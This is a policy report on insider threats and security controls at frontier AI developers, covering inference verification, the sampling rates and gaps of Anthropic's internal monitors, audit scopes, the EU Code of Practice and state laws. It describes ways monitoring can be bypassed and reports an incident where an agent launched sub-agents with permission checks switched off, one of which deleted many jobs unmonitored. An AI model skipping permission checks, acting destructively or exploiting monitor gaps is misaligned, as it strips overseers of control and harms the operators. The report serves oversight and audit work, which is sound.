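If one answer in 1,000 is altered, 1,000 checks have a 63 percent chance of finding one, and 5,000 checks have a more than 99 percent chance. But an insider could modify a model so that its answers look unchanged except when a request contains a rare phrase. If the phrase occurs once in a million requests, the developer would need about 3 million checks for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered answer. Comparing the exact probabilities the model assigns to each token could reveal the change with fewer checks, since changing the weights often shifts those probabilities slightly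 even in ordinary answers.

The method also relies on an untampered reference. If someone tampered with the model during training, before the developer recorded the fingerprint, verification would confirm the tampered version. An administrator who controls the inference servers, the trusted copy and the checker could change all three.

Inference verification offers little protection against the other two harms. A stolen copy runs elsewhere, where nobody checks it. An off-books job that uses the genuine model produces genuine outputs, which would pass any test. Signatures might help indirectly if internal tools rejected unsigned text, because an off-books model would have trouble using those tools.

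### "Eyes on everything" and the records of mid-2026

Anthropic's most relevant published plan for detecting unrecorded use is its goal of having central records of all critical AI development by January 1, 2027. The August report suggests how much work remained. Ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic used two automated monitors to review internal traffic after the fact, one that read only the model's outputs and one that also read the prompts. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the monitor selects each request independently.

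| Internal traffic | What the monitor read | Share it sampled | Chance of sampling at least one of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Outputs | All | 100% |
| Other extended-reasoning outputs involving tools | Outputs | 5% | 99% |
| Consequential tool actions by common coding agents | Prompts and outputs | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| Other traffic involving tools | Prompts and outputs | 0.2% | 18% |
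| Everything else | Prompts and outputs | 0.02%, inconsistently | 2% |

Someone who used the model for an afternoon of conversation, without tools, would probably fall in the last row. Even when a session is sampled, the monitor still has to recognize a problem. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. These researchers specialize in controlling AI systems, so the process may be better at catching a misbehaving agent than at catching a human planning a fraud.

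The monitor samples only jobs that go through the usual interface, so a higher sampling rate would not catch a job that bypasses it. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover all use of AI agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing the system in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

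In one incident involving such a gap, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and the monitoring missed those too. One of them deleted many jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared.

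Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks. Thezvi also reports that monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

This is the closest documented example of unrecorded AI use on a frontier developer's sensitive machines, though it is not a case of insider abuse because no one appears to have intended harm. An insider who avoided causing visible damage might have gone unnoticed for longer. The planned records would address that directly, especially if Anthropic compares them with power use or other measurements that the cluster's administrators don't control.

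Another incident shows why one setting should not control both a safeguard and its log. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting that turned off biological-weapons filters for outside data workers also turned off the record of what those filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people, vetted only by their employers, took part in roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic could later review exchanges only because it still had transcripts, which were separate from the missing log. It found no evidence of concerning misuse in those transcripts.

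In a smaller breach in April 2026, contractors at data-labeling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. The key gave them access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of the breach and said nobody had reached the weights. The weight protections listed under ASL-3 would not by themselves have prevented the breach, because it involved unauthorized use of the models rather than theft of the weights.

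### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Other developers' frameworks use different units, so a strict comparison is difficult. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind paired dangerous capabilities with recommended RAND levels, from SL2 up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. These recommendations have the same coverage as RAND's levels, which omit insiders at SL2.

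xAI's 2025 framework aimed to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing model weights. That leaves out states by implication, but it is unclear about insiders. A dishonest data-center technician is a non-state actor too, though the phrase usually suggests criminals and terrorists. Meta's framework of the same year reserved its tightest restrictions for models with critical risks. Only a small number of experts would have access, and Meta would protect against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The qualification makes the commitment hard to test.

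OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required security controls for models with high capabilities. The company's August 2026 monitoring rules are more detailed about models and workloads, but they don't specify what an administrator of the baseboard management controller (BMC) may do beneath the monitored software.

Theft is a smaller issue for the Chinese developer DeepSeek in one respect, because it publishes the weights of its main models and nobody needs an insider to obtain them. Its unreleased models and computing cluster still need protection, and an insider could use either without permission.

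All these companies revise their frameworks, so the 2025 wording may be out of date. The frameworks also include only what each company chose to publish. Google, for instance, designs its own security chips and runs its own data centers, and its actual controls may be much more detailed than its published policy, which is organized by capability.

### What redaction leaves uncertain

Developers have good reasons to withhold security details. Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defenses. Version 3.4 adds legal duties and personal privacy as possible reasons. In an earlier report on sabotage risk from its Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic said it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it.

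AI developers have a further reason to keep security weaknesses private, because a future model that had read about them might be better at exploiting them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic omitted the specific weaknesses of its internal monitoring from the public August report so that they would not enter search indexes or training data.

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls and redacted those caveats without identifying the six. An outsider therefore knows that the controls exist but cannot tell which have exceptions or how large the exceptions are. A caveat might be minor, such as a short delay in extending a control to a new office. It might also be that a control does not yet work at one cloud provider, which would matter a great deal to anyone assessing the risk from infrastructure insiders.

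The redactions also weaken the promise to report changes. If an exception to one control grew from one site to five, Anthropic could record the change in the private version and leave the public list unchanged. A redacted document may not even reveal what a section is about. The published table of contents of the February 2026 Risk Report includes a short appendix on weight security, but the title and contents of the appendix before it are both missing.

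Version 3.4 has some safeguards against excessive secrecy. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report, which means many of them could challenge a misleading public version. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive it. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information was sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grew. Fewer people can now leak a description of the defenses, but the change also makes errors in that description less likely to be noticed.

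A developer can let independent reviewers read sensitive material that it leaves out of its published reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for example, was based on an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report and other material from Anthropic. That report dealt mainly with sabotage by an AI model, so the review is not evidence that anyone outside Anthropic has checked the controls on its hypervisors, firmware or server rooms.

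## What outside audits and laws examine beneath the application

Customers and regulators rarely see a developer's machines. They rely on certificates, auditors' reports or legal filings, each of which covers only the systems included in its scope. The developer usually sets that scope. A clean report is useful evidence only about the systems it covers, and these often don't include the layers beneath the application.

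### How a SOC 2 report sets its boundary

SOC 2 is a standard report on a service company's controls, prepared under rules set by the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. Management describes the system it uses to serve customers, and an accounting firm judges whether the description is fair and the controls are well designed. A Type 1 report applies to a single date. For a Type 2 report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

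A SOC 2 system description can leave out a research cluster that holds an unreleased model, because the cluster serves no customers. SOC 2 is also meant mainly to reassure customers about the service they buy and the data they hand over, rather than about the developer's own model weights.

A cloud provider that hosts the service is a "subservice organization," and the developer's management chooses whether to treat it under the inclusive or the carve-out method, according to AICPA material in the US Department of Labor's *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans* (2022). Under the inclusive method, the description covers both companies and the auditor tests controls at both, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains. Under the carve-out method, the developer's auditor does not examine the provider's controls. The developer must still describe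 what the provider does and which types of controls it expects the provider to have, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*.

Carving out makes sense when thousands of customers use the same cloud, because the provider's auditor can do the work once for all of them. But the provider's report also lists controls the provider expects customers to operate, so somebody has to read the two reports together. The audit firm Schellman advises companies to check whether the provider's auditor noted any exceptions and whether they themselves perform those controls.

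The AICPA material also describes an examination of an organization's whole cybersecurity risk management program. Management is responsible for every control in the program, including those another company performs, and must describe them all. This examination would suit model weights better than a SOC 2 report that excludes the cloud provider's controls, although few outsiders ask for it.

### The scope of an ISO 27001 certificate

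ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the policies and routines an organization uses to find and handle its security risks. The organization sets the system's scope, taking into account its dependence on other companies. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which gives a reason for including or excluding each of the standard's 93 reference controls. An independent certification body audits the system and issues a certificate, normally for three years with smaller checks in between.

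The certificate states the scope in a sentence or two and may list sites. A certificate that gives its scope as "development and operation of an AI platform" and lists only a head office can be accurate and still leave out every building in which the model runs. The developer must manage the risks from its suppliers, but it may do so by collecting the provider's certificate each year.

None of the 93 controls is specifically about hypervisors, firmware or BMCs, but several would apply to them, including those on privileged access, configuration and physical security. A reader needs the Statement of Applicability and the auditor's working papers to find out whether a company applied the controls to these layers, and companies seldom publish those documents.

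Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification, as do CoreWeave and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI describes the scope of its SOC 2 report by product, naming its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. The three large clouds publish lists of the services and locations that their audits cover, and their auditors examine physical entry to data centers. Someone who reads a developer's report alongside its cloud provider's can therefore learn a fair amount about how physical access to the data centers is controlled.

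The public lists name products and places but give much less information about equipment, so a reader cannot tell whether an auditor examined accelerator firmware or the accounts on a BMC. The full SOC 2 reports may contain this information, but companies normally share them only under a confidentiality agreement. New sites also need checking, because a dedicated campus that opened after the audit period may not appear in any report.

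### Two clean reports and an untested control

Suppose a developer rents bare-metal servers, each with a BMC. The developer's SOC 2 report carves out the provider and assumes that the provider restricts administrative access to the hardware. The provider's report covers its buildings and cloud software. For bare-metal servers, it assumes that customers manage all administrator accounts, including those on the BMC, because the provider hands them over at delivery.

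| Control | Developer's report | Provider's report | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing leavers' access to the model | Tested | Outside scope | Developer's auditor |
| Restricting entry to the server room | Expected of the provider | Tested | Provider's auditor |
| Removing leavers' BMC accounts | Expected of the provider | Expected of the customer | Nobody |

Both auditors can give clean opinions without making a mistake, even if an engineer who left a year ago still has a working account that can restart a server and open its console. A customer with both reports would find the gap only by checking each control that one company expects of the other against the other's list of tests.

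The inclusive method should expose the problem, since one auditor would see both sides. A contract that assigns the BMC accounts to one company would also help, provided that company's auditor then tests them.

An auditor who tests a control on a small sample of servers can miss its failures. If 1 percent of the servers in a large fleet still have a former employee's account, a random sample of 25 has a 22 percent chance (1 − 0.99^25) of including at least one of them. The auditor would need to check about 300 servers for a 95 percent chance. It would be better to use a program to list the accounts on every server, as long as the auditor can confirm that the program reached all of them.

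### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on August 2, 2025, with enforcement starting a year later. The Code's security rules, reproduced in the institute's online copy of the official *Safety & Security Chapter*, go considerably deeper into the stack than any American law.

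| Subject | Measures listed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | A registry of every device and location; strong encryption, with keys in a TPM; alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Copying between managed devices |
| Weights in use | Decryption only into temporary memory; confidential computing "as appropriate" | When it is appropriate |
| Software with access to weights | Approval of each person and program, rechecked at least every six months; limits on output | Administrators who go beneath that software |
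| Data centers | Entry only for people who need it; regular inspections for intruders and unauthorized devices | What authorized technicians may do inside |
| Insiders | Background checks on employees and contractors who have or might get access to the weights; training; integrity tests of staff | Whether a cloud provider's staff count as contractors |
| Scheduler, hypervisor, firmware, BMC | None by name | How the general rules apply |

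A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change. It also defines its own "Security Goal," which lists the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must address insiders, but the Code does not specify how privileged an insider it must cover. A developer could argue that a goal like Anthropic's, which leaves out the people with the deepest access, is enough, but the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, could disagree.

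The Code covers unauthorized access as well as theft, so in principle it applies to off-the-books use, but none of its listed measures compares approved jobs with actual use of the machines. It also calls for software that detects intrusions on "all networks and devices," which is difficult to provide for a BMC or a network card that can't run ordinary security tools.

A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. That makes sense for preventing catastrophes, since a thief gains little that isn't already public. As open models improve, though, the exemption will cover older models that their developers still consider valuable.

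The AI Office receives much more information than the public does. Before putting a model on the market, a company following the Code must report its Security Goal, all its security measures and how they meet the goal, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's. The company can't redact this report unless national security law requires it. It must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models. A company may never have to file a report for a model it keeps internal.

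The Code is weaker on independent security reviews. It requires them only "if internal expertise is inadequate," so a company with a strong security team could decide that it doesn't need one. The company must give the AI Office any available report from such a review, subject to confidentiality agreements.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the AI Office can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The Office can inspect a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, but the AI Act does not expressly give it a right to open a server rack. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting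 of the Code's security chapter had wanted an AI safety unit of 100.

On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), but the Commission did not name the recipients. Written answers can reveal that a company has no policy on BMC accounts, but are much less likely to reveal that it doesn't follow the policy it has. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which might help reveal such violations.

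### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how they approach securing unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties."

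That wording avoids the dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky, because a cloud technician is either an internal or an external party and the framework has to address both. But it doesn't cover running a model without permission, which neither modifies nor transfers the weights. A separate clause requires the framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so the clause wouldn't cover an insider who secretly used a model to plan an ordinary fraud.

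SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer whose framework never mentions hypervisors has made no promise about them that the state could enforce. A developer can also weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. That publication requirement would at least make a change like Anthropic's May 2025 footnote harder to overlook.

Under the law's clause on weights, a developer must report a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft by a storage administrator that hurt no one might therefore have no duty under that clause to tell the state. Developers must report qualifying incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

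SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether its machines match its framework. The attorney general can seek penalties, and the law forbids materially false statements about compliance, but a developer may redact details to protect its cybersecurity. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, warns that without third-party verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Such limited enforcement seems especially likely for the lower layers, where even the developer may not know that a control has failed.

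New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that its duty on model weights closely follows California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will register large developers and oversee incident reports, and a new unit under the attorney general will enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate includes a section on rulemaking, which could allow more specific requirements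 later.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must be competent in frontier model safety, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Competence in frontier model safety is a different skill from examining firmware.

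The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. If the framework requires two-party approval for access to weights, the auditor can test whether approvals happened. But a developer whose framework doesn't mention BMCs can pass without any controls on them. The public will get a summary and a redacted report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that the law gives state officials no explicit right to the unredacted version, so they may see no more than the public does.

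Developers could close much of this gap by writing better frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code and SB 53, suggests RAND's SL3 as the security goal for a model with serious hacking ability. METR cautions that its suggested measures may not be sufficient. A developer that adopted the template would need to add the scheduler, hypervisor and BMC, which RAND's benchmarks don't name.

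### Should outsiders test the infrastructure?

No frontier developer appears to have published an independent test in which someone with the access of a hypervisor administrator or data-center technician tried to obtain weights or run an unrecorded job. The METR employee who tested Anthropic's internal monitoring worked on a different problem, and NCC Group reviewed the design of Amazon's Nitro but did not run practical tests. Developers may have commissioned private tests, but outsiders can't give them credit for unpublished results.

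The main argument for such tests is that organizations have been wrong when they assessed themselves. The NSA declared measures complete, but auditors later found them unfinished, and they found the unlocked racks by going into the rooms. An outside tester can also ask the developer and the provider the same question and learn whether each is relying on the other for the same protection.

Developers have reasonable objections to giving evaluators deep access. Each evaluator would become another insider with access to the infrastructure. A written account of weaknesses would be valuable to a thief, and a careless test could interrupt a service or damage a training run. The cloud provider would also have to agree, since its equipment may serve other customers.

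Giving a small group of evaluators access adds fairly little risk of theft. With the 99.9 percent trust assumed in the earlier example, adding five evaluators to 50 people with access would raise the chance of a theft from about 4.9 to 5.4 percent. The evaluators also don't need access to the real weights. The developer could put a worthless file of the same size on a server configured like the others, then see whether a tester with the ordinary privileges of a technician or administrator can obtain it. To test for off-books use, the tester could run a harmless job that only a few executives know about. Staff from the developer and the provider could watch the tests, and the public report could give the conclusions without the methods.

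The Illinois law may not lead to tests like these. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, auditors can demand all "materials" reasonably necessary for their work, subject to the developer's protective security rules. Documents and logs clearly qualify as materials, but a developer might refuse hands-on access to a server.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the law require developers to secure their whole development environment against threats from inside and outside the company, share details with a government agency on request, and regularly test their own defenses. Independent evaluators would review the developers' model evaluations and risk reports. The proposal would be stronger if those evaluators, or a specialist security firm, also tested the infrastructure.

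### Evidence for each layer

An adequate audit would combine records with direct observation, and would obtain the records from someone other than the administrator under examination wherever possible.

| Layer | Records to collect | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Access lists, approvals, query logs | Confirm that a test query appears in the log and a forbidden one fails |
| Job scheduler | All jobs and the approvals behind them; people who can change either | Run an unannounced harmless job and see who responds |
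| Operating system | Privileged accounts, emergency access, log settings | Compare running software with the approved version on a random sample |
| Hypervisor | People who can copy, move or inspect virtual machines; logs of each action | Take an authorized snapshot of a test machine and trace the record |
| Firmware | Inventory of devices and versions, including accelerators; suppliers' signatures | Measure installed firmware independently of the host |
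| BMC | Every account, its owner and its sessions | Confirm that a leaver's account no longer works |
| Storage and keys | Location of every copy and backup; people who can release keys | Ask a storage administrator to open an encrypted test file |
| Network | Permitted routes out; volumes sent on each | Send a large test file and see whether the limit and alarm work |
| Building | Entry logs, repair tickets, camera coverage, disposal of parts | Visit without notice and compare open racks with the day's approved repairs |

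The tests in the hypervisor and building rows require the cloud provider's cooperation, and the test in the BMC row may too. A developer could negotiate this cooperation in its contract, perhaps by accepting a test that the provider's auditor performs for several AI customers at once.

Before sampling machines, the auditor should establish how many there are. The developer's inventory may omit a test cluster or a recently opened site. Comparing it with the provider's invoices and the power readings for each rack should reveal most omissions.
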